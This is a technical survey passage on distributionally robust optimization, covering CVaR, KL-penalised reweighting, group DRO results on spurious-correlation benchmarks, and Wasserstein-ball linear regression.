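Here f*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. It appears because, once λ and τ are fixed, the adversary can choose the factor t = nqᵢ separately for each example. Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality for r > 0 when f is continuous at 1. For KL, f*(s) = eˢ − 1, and minimising over τ leaves λr + λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)]. The weights in the table's second row have a KL divergence of 0.33, so they are the worst weights in a ball of that radius. The formula gives 0.33 + 2.43 = 2.76, which matches the weighted loss.

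### Conditional value at risk and the maximum

A simpler rule caps every example's weight at 1/(αn) for some share α between 0 and 1. The adversary then assigns this maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses, working down until the weights sum to 1. The resulting weighted average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst α share of losses. The losses 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a CVaR of 6.5 at α = 0.5 and 10 at α = 0.25. The capped adversary in the opening section, which could give B a weight of at most 0.75, used α = 2/3.

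CVaR is also an f-divergence worst case, with f equal to zero for factors up to 1/α and infinite above that. It has the dual form

CVaR = min over τ of τ + (1/α) E[max(ℓ − τ, 0)],

and the best τ is the threshold above which the worst α share begins. In the four-loss example with α = 0.5, τ = 3 gives 3 + 2 × 7/4 = 6.5. Total variation combines this objective with the maximum. An adversary that may move a share r of the total weight takes it from the lowest losses and gives it to the single highest one.

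Hu, Wang and Lyu (2022), in *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning*, call the loss on one example an individual loss and the rule that combines them an aggregate loss. Reweighting changes only the aggregate loss, replacing the usual average, while adversarial training keeps the average and changes the individual loss. The most extreme replacement is the maximal loss, maxᵢ ℓᵢ, which CVaR equals when α is at most 1/n.

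### An easy inner problem that ties the examples together

The weighted loss Σ qᵢℓᵢ is linear in the example weights qᵢ, however complicated the network, and the permitted weights form a convex set. The inner maximisation is therefore a convex problem in which every local maximum is global, unlike the search for the worst pixel changes. Solving it takes one exponential per example under a KL penalty and a sort for CVaR. The maximising weights under the KL penalty are also unique, so for smooth losses Danskin's theorem gives an ordinary gradient, Σ qᵢ∇ℓᵢ, at those weights.

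Each weight depends on every loss. Raising one example's loss lowers the weight of all the others, so computing exact weights takes a forward pass over the whole dataset before each update. Applying the formula within each minibatch avoids this but gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the adversary can then shift weight only within a batch, not from an easy batch to a hard one. For example, if half of a large dataset has loss 1 and half has loss 3, with λ = 1, the true objective is 2.43, but random batches of one, two and four examples give average estimates of 2.00, 2.22 and 2.34.

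When the objective depends on fewer examples, a random batch is more likely to contain none of them. With α = 0.01 and batches of 64, more than half the batches contain no example from the worst 1%. Small batches also give noisy gradients, since the few examples with large weights contribute most of the true gradient and a batch may contain several of them or none.

One response is to accept the bias and control its size. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy and colleagues (2020) bound the bias for CVaR and χ² objectives. The bound depends on the batch size, not the dataset size, so a batch large enough for the desired accuracy stays large enough as the dataset grows. For convex losses, they prove that the number of gradient evaluations need not depend on the number of training examples or parameters. For CVaR, their bound on the number of evaluations grows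 in proportion to 1/α, whereas earlier bounds grew with 1/α², so going from the worst 10% to the worst 1% multiplies the bound by 10 instead of 100. In their experiments, the methods were 9 to 36 times more efficient than using the full dataset at every step.

### Unbiased gradients from capped weights

The dual formula is another solution, because for fixed τ and λ it is an average over examples. Ordinary minibatches therefore give unbiased gradients when τ and λ are trained along with θ. For KL, however, the average contains exp((ℓ − τ)/λ). At λ = 0.1, an example whose loss is 3 above τ contributes a factor of e³⁰, about 10¹³, which can ruin a training run in one step.

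Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp*, keep the dual form but change the divergence so that no weight can exceed M times its original value, for a chosen M above 1. At λ = 1, the objective becomes

min over τ of τ − 1 + M · E[log(1 + exp(ℓ − τ)/M)].

The logarithm is now inside the expectation, so a random example gives an unbiased gradient of this objective. The formula approximates the exponential for small losses but grows only linearly for large ones. Losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.27 and 0.73 when M = 2, and 0.14 and 0.86 when M = 10, which is close to the uncapped 0.12 and 0.88. Gladin and colleagues show that the formula includes both the log-sum-exp objective and CVaR as limiting cases.

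A larger cap M brings the objective closer to log-sum-exp but makes the gradients noisier. For convex losses, the bound on the error after N steps has one term proportional to M/√N and another proportional to κ/M, where κ is the average squared factor by which the uncapped adversary multiplies the weights. Choosing M to balance the two terms gives a bound of order N^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many steps. κ ranges from 1 for uniform weights to n when one of the n examples has all the weight, so the guarantee is weakest when the objective is close to the maximal loss.

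### Sampling hard examples more often

Instead of multiplying gradients by the weights, training can draw examples with probabilities equal to the weights and then treat the batch normally. This puts hard examples into most batches and keeps easy ones from using up computation. Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, avoid the full pass over the data by remembering old losses:

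1. Store the most recently computed loss for every training example.
2. Draw a batch with probabilities proportional to exp(ℓ/λ), using the stored losses.
3. Compute the current losses for that batch and overwrite the stored values.
4. Take a gradient step. Optionally, multiply each example's gradient by exp((new loss − stored loss)/λ), within fixed limits, to correct for the outdated weight.

With 268 brain scans, the stored losses took 2,144 bytes and the sampling added 0.006% to the time per update. Fidon and colleagues prove that, without the optional correction, the gradient of the robust loss becomes as small as desired in a finite number of steps if the ReLU network is large enough and the learning rate small enough. They give no convergence rate, so the theorem does not show how long training takes.

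They tested the method on MNIST after removing 99% of the threes from the training set. At λ = 0.1, accuracy on threes was more than 15 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. They then trained a standard medical-imaging network to outline brain tumours, and scored it by the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline on a scale from 0 to 100. The interquartile range shows how much the middle half of the 125 test cases varied:

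| Region | Mean, ordinary / reweighted | Interquartile range, ordinary / reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing tumour | 73.0 / 74.5 | 15.6 / 13.8 |
| Tumour core | 83.9 / 84.1 | 14.3 / 12.5 |
| Whole tumour | 90.7 / 90.6 | 5.4 / 5.9 |

These runs used λ = 0.01 and an optimiser with momentum. The gains were modest and occurred in the two regions where ordinary training was least consistent. Lowering λ to 0.001 brought the mean and median scores for all three regions below those of ordinary training.

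### The cost of minimising a maximum

As λ goes to zero, the dependence on the whole dataset becomes unavoidable. Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Inside the Ball*, study how many evaluations of single losses and their gradients it takes to bring the maximum of N convex functions within ε of its minimum. They assume that each loss changes by at most one unit per unit of distance and that the solution lies within distance 1 of the origin. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the costs are:

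| Method | Evaluations | With N = 10⁶, ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, stochastic gradient descent | ε⁻² | 10⁶ |
| Maximum, subgradient method | Nε⁻² | 10¹² |
| Maximum, smoothed by log-sum-exp | Nε⁻¹ | 10⁹ |
| Maximum, Carmon and colleagues | Nε^(−2/3) + ε^(−8/3) | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Maximum, lower limit for any such method | Nε^(−2/3) + ε⁻² | 10⁸ |

The smoothed method also needs gradients that do not change too abruptly. By these estimates, minimizing the average loss takes about one pass over the million examples, while minimizing the maximum loss takes at least a hundred passes in the worst case. The proof of the lower bound constructs functions that form a hidden chain. Only one of the N functions reveals the next link, and finding that function takes a number of queries proportional to N.

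The faster algorithm works because weights computed at one point stay roughly correct nearby. If θ moves by no more than about ε, no loss changes by more than ε, and the exponential weights change only by a limited factor. The algorithm computes all N losses once at the centre of a small ball, then samples examples from the resulting weights while it minimises inside the ball. It multiplies each example's gradient by exp(Δ/λ), where Δ is the change in that example's loss from its value at the centre. Fidon and colleagues' correction for outdated losses has the same form. However, the guarantee for the convex case doesn't carry over, because their stored losses can come from distant points in training and the network is not convex.

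### The case for the maximal loss

Given these drawbacks, minimising the maximum needs a justification. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) argue in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* that some rare examples carry information that common ones lack. In face detection, most non-face images look nothing like a face, so a classifier can do well by looking for an oval with eyes. Only rare images, such as an oval watermelon with something like eyes, teach it to check for a nose and mouth. If rare cases make up less than 1% of the data, a model with 1% average error may get all of them wrong.

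Their theorem gives conditions under which a few rare examples are enough. Suppose every classifier with low error on common cases has an error on rare cases that is either at most ε or above some larger value c. The rare examples then only have to rule out the classifiers with error above c among those that the common examples leave. The number of rare examples needed grows roughly with 1/c instead of 1/ε. In the face example, each missing feature accounts for at least an eighth of the rare cases, so c = 1/8. With ε = 0.01, 1/c is 8 and 1/ε is 100. The number needed also falls because there are fewer classifiers left to tell apart.

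The theorem assumes that the learner finds a classifier with no training errors, by any method. A model with zero loss on every example minimises both the average and the maximum loss, which is one reason reweighting can leave a classifier unchanged. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler argue that, in practice, focusing on the maximum loss reaches such a model sooner.

The Focused Online Learning (FOL) algorithm treats training as a game between the learner and a sampler that chooses the next example. The sampler draws half its examples uniformly and half in proportion to adjustable weights. After each draw, it multiplies that example's weight by exp(ηℓ/p), where η is a step size, ℓ is the learner's loss on the example, and p is the probability with which the sampler drew it. Dividing by p compensates for drawing some examples less often than others. With n training examples, a tree of partial sums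 lets the sampler draw and update in about log n operations, without recomputing the other losses. If the learner makes at most C mistakes on any sequence of examples, about n + C steps produce a set of classifiers whose majority vote is right on all the training data. Plain stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of nC steps.

Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler tested FOL on about 28,000 image crops of faces and 246,000 of other things. FOL reached zero training error in about 30 passes over the data, while stochastic gradient descent still had 0.13% training error after 14,000 passes. Test error was 0.14% for FOL and 0.35% for gradient descent. When only 0.13% of images are misclassified, uniform sampling draws one of them about once every twelve batches of 64, whereas each FOL batch contains about 32 useful examples on average.

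However, the data favoured FOL. To make zero error attainable, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler first trained a network in the ordinary way and discarded every image it misclassified from both the training and test data. This removed around an eighth of the faces, along with many of the examples most likely to have wrong labels. The experiment supports the claim about speed on clean data but does not test the method on noisy data.

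### Mislabelled examples

A mislabelled example has a high loss when the model classifies the image correctly, so a reweighting adversary puts more weight on examples that the learner should ignore. A single contradiction can make the maximal loss useless as a training objective. Suppose a two-class dataset contains the same image twice with opposite labels. Whatever probability the model gives, one copy has a cross-entropy of at least log 2. A model that gives each class a probability of 1/2 on every image has a maximal loss of exactly log 2, so it minimises the maximal loss without learning to tell the classes apart.

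Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler acknowledge the problem and suggest two known remedies. The first is to train on a random subsample small enough that it probably contains no outliers. In their worked case, the subsample has at least a 97% chance of excluding every outlier while keeping enough rare examples, provided that rare examples outnumber outliers by about 4,600 to one. If ten examples in a million were mislabelled, the data would need about 46,000 rare examples, nearly 5% of the total. The second remedy is to let the learner leave out up to K examples it chooses and minimise the maximum loss over the rest. This requires a good guess for K, and the learner may discard informative rare examples instead of mislabelled ones, since both have high losses.

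CVaR limits the damage from a single wrong label because no example can have a weight above 1/(αn). The capped version of log-sum-exp gives similar protection. Neither protects against many wrong labels. If 2% of the labels are wrong and α is 0.01, the 1% of examples with the highest losses can all be mislabelled.

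## Why reweighting can leave a classifier unchanged

Even when every label is correct, training against a reweighting adversary can produce the same classifier as training on the average loss. One reason is that accuracy just counts errors, and an adversary that may reweight any example can only inflate that count. The other is that a large network can fit every training example, which leaves no high losses to emphasise.

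### Reweighting a count of errors

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the f-divergence worst case ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rates. Suppose, for instance, that no example may count more than five times its usual weight (CVaR with α = 0.2). The adversary gives every error the maximum weight, so a classifier with 5% errors gets a worst-case error of 25%, one with 10% errors gets 50%, and their order doesn't change. For any classifier with 20% errors or more, all the weight is on errors and the worst-case error is 100%. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give the general formula for capped weights, min{1, error/α}.

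For other f-divergences the argument goes as follows:

1. All wrong answers have the same loss. Because f is convex, the adversary loses nothing by multiplying the weight of every wrong example by one factor a and that of every right example by another factor b.
2. If the error rate is p, the adversary maximises pa subject to pa + (1 − p)b = 1 and p f(a) + (1 − p) f(b) ≤ r, where r is the radius of the ball.
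3. The classifier enters this problem only through p. When p is larger, the adversary can reach the same weighted error with less distortion of the weights, and it spends the leftover budget on raising the error further. The worst case therefore increases with p until it reaches 1.

In a KL ball of radius 0.5, error rates of 5% and 10% become worst-case error rates of about 38% and 50%. The ratio between them shrinks, but the ranking stays the same, so choosing a regularisation strength by its worst-case error on held-out data gives the one with the lowest ordinary error.

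This result need not hold for a classifier that answers at random, because its expected loss on an example can lie between 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues take five classifiers, each 90% accurate, no two of which get the same example wrong. With α = 0.1, each has a worst-case error of 100%. If we draw one of them at random for each prediction, no example has an expected loss above 0.2, so the worst-case error falls to 20% while average accuracy stays at 90%. This holds only if the adversary must fix its weights before the draw. If it could choose them afterwards, the worst-case error would be 100% again.

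### Surrogate losses

Cross-entropy takes many different values, so reweighting does change the training objective. Two further theorems by Hu and colleagues show that this change has limited benefit for the classifier.

One theorem gives conditions under which minimising the worst case leads to the same predictions as minimising the average, on every input to which the worst distribution gives any weight. The learner must know the true data distribution and be able to choose any function. The theorem also requires f to be differentiable, and the surrogate to treat the classes symmetrically and to be *calibrated*, meaning that minimising its average under these ideal conditions gives the most accurate classifier possible. Cross-entropy meets both requirements on the surrogate. To see why the predictions match, suppose that 70% of the images that look like x show dogs, and that the robust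 classifier predicts "cat". Its loss is higher on the dogs, so the adversary puts extra weight on them, which pushes the prediction back to "dog".

The other theorem covers finite data and restricted models, including neural networks, as long as the model outputs a single number and the loss is differentiable. Any stationary point of the reweighted objective (a point where its gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary average training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss's slope is the original loss's slope multiplied by a factor that grows with the loss. The adversary's weights can serve as this factor because they are larger for examples with higher losses.

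The KL penalty is an example. Its objective, λ log E[exp(ℓ/λ)], has the same minimiser as E[exp(ℓ/λ)], because the logarithm is an increasing function. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. At λ = 1, exp(ℓ) is 1 + e⁻ᵐ, so reweighted training on the logistic loss is equivalent to average training on the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ. Both losses are calibrated, so with an unrestricted model they lead to the same classifier, the most accurate one for the training distribution. The exponential loss is far more sensitive to outliers. At m = −5, it is about 148, while the logistic loss is about 5. With a restricted model, the two losses can still produce different classifiers, but the theory gives no reason to expect the steeper one to make fewer errors after a shift in the data.

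Regression is different because the model is trained on the same loss it is judged by, and that loss can take more than two values. Suppose one model has squared errors of 1 and 3 on two examples, and another has 0 and 3.6. The second has the lower average, 1.8 against 2. But if the adversary can put a weight of 0.75 on the worse example, the weighted averages become 2.5 for the first model and 2.7 for the second, so the first is better in the worst case. Reweighting can therefore make a regression model more robust, though Hu and colleagues warn that it also makes the result very sensitive to outliers.

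### Networks that fit all their training data

If every training loss is zero, every weighted average of the losses is also zero. The same holds approximately when the losses are tiny. In one bird dataset discussed below, the smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 training images, so the average loss in that group can be at most 4,795/56, or about 86, times the overall average. If the overall average is 0.0001, the group average must be below 0.009.

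This argument shows only that all perfectly fitted models do equally well on the training objective, so the weights could still influence which of these models training produces. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that under certain conditions the weights have no such influence. (ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation.) Their results cover any method that minimises a weighted average loss, even if the weights change at every step, including most forms of reweighting DRO.

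A linear model with three parameters and two examples illustrates the proof. The inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the targets are 1 and 2, and training starts from zero. Under squared loss, each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so the parameters always have the form (a, b, b). Many settings fit both examples, such as (1, 2, 0), but the only one of that form is (1, 1, 1). Giving an example more weight changes how quickly a or b reaches 1 but cannot change the end point.

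With logistic loss, the parameters grow without bound, but their direction converges to that of the *max-margin classifier*, the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible. This definition doesn't involve the example weights. For a large margin m, the loss is close to e⁻ᵐ, so multiplying it by 5 has the same effect as reducing m by log 5, about 1.6, which becomes negligible as the margins grow.

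| Model and loss | Main conditions | Compared with average training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, squared loss | Linearly independent inputs; training loss reaches zero | Same parameters |
| Linear, logistic loss | As above; no weight shrinks to zero; direction settles | Same direction |
| Very wide network, squared loss | Weights settle at positive values; smooth activations; small learning rate | Predictions differ by an amount that vanishes with width |
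| The same, with a penalty on parameter size | Training loss falls below ε | Predictions differ by roughly √ε |

All four results compare training runs from the same starting point. The last row implies that a penalty makes a difference only if it is strong enough to stop the network from fitting its training data closely. In a small demonstration, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model on six handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. With no penalty or a weak one, average training, fixed weights and group-based DRO all converged to the same parameters. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, the three results differed.

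The theorems assume unlimited training time and cover wide networks that behave almost like linear models throughout training, which ordinary networks may not do. To get around the result, Zhai and colleagues suggest using more data or a pretrained starting point, either of which changes the end point of training directly. They also suggest a loss that falls off with the margin m like 1/mᵏ instead of e⁻ᵐ. Multiplying this loss by 5 is the same as dividing m by 5^(1/k), and this effect doesn't fade as margins grow, so the weights stay relevant.

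Reweighting also makes a difference when training stops early. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common classes apart by step 40, common classes from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare classes apart at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had made balanced progress on all these distinctions by step 70. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, features of the common classes are learned about √R times sooner, where R is the ratio of class sizes. Weights proportional to the inverse square root of class size remove the delay, but training reaches the same solution with or without them.

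### Restricting the adversary to known groups

Hu and colleagues' theorems assume an adversary that can reweight each example separately. Their remedy is to sort the data into groups and let the adversary reweight only whole groups. This can change which of two classifiers has the lower worst-case error. Suppose a tenth of the data belongs to a minority group. Classifier A makes errors on 5% of all examples, all in the minority group, so it gets half of that group wrong. Classifier B makes errors on 10% of each group. If the adversary can multiply the weight of any example by up to five, it can raise A's error to 25% and B's to 50%, so A is better. If it can only reweight whole groups, it can raise A's error to 50%, but B's stays at 10%, so B is better.

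The user has to supply the groups, based on how they believe the data may shift. The groups can be classes, as in worst-class adversarial training, subcategories, or the times and places of collection. Hu and colleagues tested the idea with linear models on eight datasets, using classes as groups. Reweighting individual examples gave a higher ordinary error than average training on all eight. Reweighting groups lowered the error under the worst shift in class frequencies on seven. On a letter-recognition dataset, the error under that shift was 36.6% for average training, 34.7% for individual weights and 22.5% for group weights, but group weights raised ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

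*Group DRO* takes the idea to its limit by minimising the largest average loss of any group. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups. Because the expected loss is linear in the mixing proportions, the worst mixture always consists of one group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train it with one adjustable weight q_g per group:

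1. Pick a group g at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the model's loss on the example and η is a step size, then rescale all the group weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the example's loss, multiplied by q_g.

The weights accumulate past losses, so the emphasis moves gradually instead of jumping to whichever group is currently worst. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm with such jumps was unstable. For convex losses, the error of the averaged parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Each pass over the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training because only a few group weights need updating.

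### Group DRO with and without strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues chose tasks with a *spurious correlation*, in which a feature predicts the label in most of the training data but has no real connection to it. Each combination of label and spurious feature forms a group.

- Waterbirds has photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, which usually match the bird. The smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land, out of 4,795 training images.
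- CelebA has celebrity faces to classify by hair colour, which correlates with gender. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men, out of 162,770.
- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often accompany contradictions. The smallest group is 1,521 implied sentences containing such words, out of 206,175.

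They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image network on the first two datasets and the language model BERT on the third. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on the worst group, for average training and then for group DRO:

| Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained to convergence | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on parameter size | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | not reported |
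| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

In the top row, every model correctly classifies at least 99% of the training examples in its worst group. Group DRO makes almost no difference there on CelebA and MultiNLI, as the interpolation argument predicts. On Waterbirds it was 17 points better, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the whole row as showing no improvement. The weights may still have had some influence on Waterbirds, because perfect training accuracy doesn't require zero loss and real training runs are finite.

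Strong regularisation makes average training worse for the smallest groups. When a network can't fit all the training data, the errors under average training fall on the group that contributes least to the average. The penalty was 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. On Waterbirds, average training then reached only 35.7% accuracy on the worst group, even on the training data, whereas group DRO reached 97.5%. A stronger penalty didn't help BERT, but early stopping did. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

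Small groups still had the largest gap between training and test performance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This term is larger for smaller groups, so the adversary gives them more weight. Worst-group accuracy under the strong penalty rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

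A simpler alternative fixes the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. After tuning both methods, equal weighting reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for average training and 77.7% for group DRO. Equal weights don't ensure equal losses, because some groups are harder to fit.

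For convex losses, the group DRO solution is always among the minimisers of the weighted loss for some fixed set of group weights, although finding those weights means solving the DRO problem first. Without convexity, there may be no such weights. For example, suppose three models have losses on two groups of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). The third has the lowest worst-group loss. Under any fixed weights that sum to 1, its weighted loss is 0.6, while one of the other two has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so minimising the weighted loss never selects the third.

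### How much group information is enough

Labelling every training example with its group is expensive, and later work suggests that a small, balanced set can be enough. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network on the average loss, then refits only the final layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The method assumes the network has already learned the useful features but relies too much on the spurious ones.

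Some researchers then reported gains from retraining the last layer on held-out data as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced most of the benefit to better group balance. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples separately for training and retraining, keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly beat average training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Balancing the classes can improve group balance without group labels, but not when the classes are already equal in size. MultiNLI's classes are already equal, and no version of last-layer retraining beat average training on it.

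Weights can matter in the last layer because it has few parameters and often cannot fit all the held-out data. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) derive the best weight for a minority class under squared loss and Gaussian features. If the minority is 20% of the data, the usual weight is 4, the ratio of the class sizes, but the best weight is 7 when there are five examples per parameter. With fewer than two and a half examples per parameter, no weight equalises the errors of the two classes. Discarding majority examples until the classes are the same size works less well, because it throws away 60% of the data.

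Tuning also needs group information. *SAGE* (2026) includes a comparison with Just Train Twice, which trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first misclassified. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.1% with group labels on the validation data and 40.6% without them. The lower figure is about the same as average training achieved in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. The theorem on error counts probably explains this, since without groups there is little to tune on except average accuracy. Group labels are not always essential, though. On Waterbirds, DISC reached 88.7% without any, against 89.9% for group DRO and 92.9% for DFR.

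A lower group loss doesn't guarantee better predictions either. In the text-labelling experiments of *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard DRO had a lower average group loss than ordinary fine-tuning. But its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, was 2.11 points lower on broad categories and 1.35 points lower on finer ones. A version with a different reweighting rule raised both F1 scores by 1.13 points.

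The favourable results mostly come from datasets with plenty of minority examples for tuning. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and DFR with only 800 training images and 200 validation images. The smallest group had eight images for training and two for validation. Both methods generally did worse than methods that use explanations of the model's decisions to correct it. The most consistent of these generates altered images to fill the missing groups, so it changes the examples as well as their weights. Delzer and Bender also found tuning unreliable, because the measured accuracy of a group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

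## Moving examples under one budget for the whole dataset

An adversary that only reweights examples cannot test a model on inputs missing from the training set. Yang, Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of a face detector whose training images include nobody from some minority group. No choice of weights can make those faces contribute to the training loss. A transport adversary can move training examples to new positions. If it has one budget for the whole dataset, it can move some examples a long way and leave others unchanged, which an adversary with a separate limit on each example cannot do.

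### The Wasserstein ball

A transport plan specifies where the weight 1/n of each example goes. For each plan, we can average the p-th power of the distance travelled over all the weight, then take the p-th root. The Wasserstein distance of order p between two distributions is the smallest value this gives for any plan that turns one into the other. A ball of radius δ around Pₙ therefore allows any plan whose average distanceᵖ is at most δᵖ.

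With 100 examples and δ = 0.1, the adversary can move every example by 0.1, whatever p is. If it moves only one example, that example can travel a distance of 10 when p = 1, 1 when p = 2 and 0.32 when p = 4. As p grows, this limit approaches 0.1, the limit for a per-example adversary. The adversary may also move only part of an example's weight, and that part can go further. In classification, the distance between examples with different labels is usually set to infinity, so only the inputs move.

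The choice of distance determines which new data the adversary can reach. A face from a missing group may be further from the training images, measured pixel by pixel, than a noisy copy of a face already there, so a small ball would cover the noisy copy but not the new face. Kuhn and colleagues show that the ball becomes a total variation ball if the distance between any two different examples is set to 1.

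### One price for all examples

The budget ties all the examples together, but duality separates them again. For a radius δ above zero,

max over Q in the ball of E_Q[ℓ] = min over λ ≥ 0 of λδᵖ + E[sup over z′ of ℓ(z′) − λ‖z′ − z‖ᵖ],

where the expectation on the right is over the training examples z. The argument has three steps:

1. Replace the budget with a price λ per unit of distanceᵖ, and give the adversary an allowance of λδᵖ. A plan within the original budget never costs more than the allowance, so the right-hand side is at least as large as the true worst case for every λ.
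2. Without a budget, no example's move restricts another's. The adversary sends each example to the position where the loss minus the charge is largest, which turns one search over distributions into n separate searches over positions.
3. The adversary can follow one plan for half of the weight and another plan for the rest. The worst-case loss is therefore a concave function of the budget δᵖ, and some straight line touches its graph from above at the chosen budget. The slope of that line is the price that makes the two sides equal.

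Kuhn and colleagues give a short proof that requires little more than an upper semicontinuous loss, one that never jumps downwards at a limit. Earlier proofs started with p = 1 and a finite dataset, then used more advanced tools for the general case. The dual here doesn't need τ, the second number that makes the weights sum to 1 in the dual of the f-divergence ball, because a transport plan always sends exactly 1/n of the probability mass from each example.

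### Linear regression with a pooled budget

In linear regression the adversary's problem has an almost explicit solution, which Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, derive for every p from 2 to infinity. The model predicts β · x, the loss is the squared error, and the adversary may move the inputs but not the outputs. Moving an input by a distance t changes the prediction by at most t‖β‖*, where ‖β‖* is the dual norm. (If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, ‖β‖* is the sum of the absolute values of β's entries.) The adversary always pushes a prediction further from its target, so the worst case is the largest value of

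(1/n) Σ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖*)²

over budgets tᵢ ≥ 0 whose average p-th power is at most δᵖ, where rᵢ is the residual, the error on example i before any move.

Take four examples with residuals 0, 0, 0 and 2, a radius of 0.5 and ‖β‖* = 1. The clean loss is 4/4 = 1. The adversary's best moves depend on p:

| Order p | Move of each point with residual 0 | Move of the last point | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
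| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.96 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 1.82 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

At p = 2, the adversary uses the whole budget on the last point. When we expand the square, the tᵢ² terms add up to the same total however the adversary divides the budget, so only the 2|rᵢ|tᵢ terms matter, and these are zero for the points that the model fits exactly. For larger p, a long move uses up the budget faster, so the adversary spreads its moves more evenly.

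The dual gives the same answer at p = 2. For a fixed multiplier λ above 1, each example's move can be computed separately. An example with residual r moves by r/(λ − 1) and contributes r²λ/(λ − 1). The dual objective is then λ/4 + λ/(λ − 1). Its minimum is at λ = 3, where it equals 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25. Every example then moves by half its residual, so the last one moves by 1 and the others do not move.

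If all four residuals are 1 instead, the clean loss is still 1, but the adversary's best plan for every p moves each point by 0.5, and the worst case is 2.25. At p = 2 the two datasets have the same worst case, so concentrating the error in a few examples gives the learner no advantage against this pooled budget. At p = ∞ the dataset with one large error has a lower worst case, 1.75 against 2.25, because an adversary with a cap on each example adds a term proportional to the average absolute residual, which is smaller for that dataset.

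The two ends of this range, p = 2 and p = ∞, give known methods. At p = 2 the worst case simplifies to (√(mean squared residual) + δ‖β‖*)². If distance is the largest change in any coordinate, minimising this expression gives the square-root Lasso, a standard method for regression in which only a few inputs matter. At p = ∞ the objective is adversarial training for linear regression.

### Error rates across p

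Stefansson and colleagues also study how well the robust solution recovers the true coefficients when nobody attacks the data, using the in-sample error, which is the average squared gap between the fitted and true noise-free outputs at the training inputs. With bounded inputs and Gaussian noise, a radius proportional to √(log d/n), for d input variables and n examples, keeps this error to at most order n^(−1/2) with high probability. The bound improves to order 1/n if distance is the largest change in any coordinate and the inputs satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition, which rules out certain strong correlations among the variables.

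Neither rate depends on p. A general bound from earlier work shrinks only like n^(−1/(2p)), which is n^(−1/4) at p = 2 and gives no improvement with more data at p = ∞. In the new bound for the slower rate, p mainly affects the type of average taken over the noise, which is the root mean square at p = 2 and the mean absolute value at p = ∞. For Gaussian noise, the mean absolute value is about 80% of the root mean square.

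The recommended radius also doesn't depend on the noise level, a property statisticians call pivotal. The usual Lasso isn't pivotal, so its user has to estimate the noise before setting the penalty. The square-root Lasso and adversarial regression were already known to be pivotal, and the new proof extends this to every method between them.

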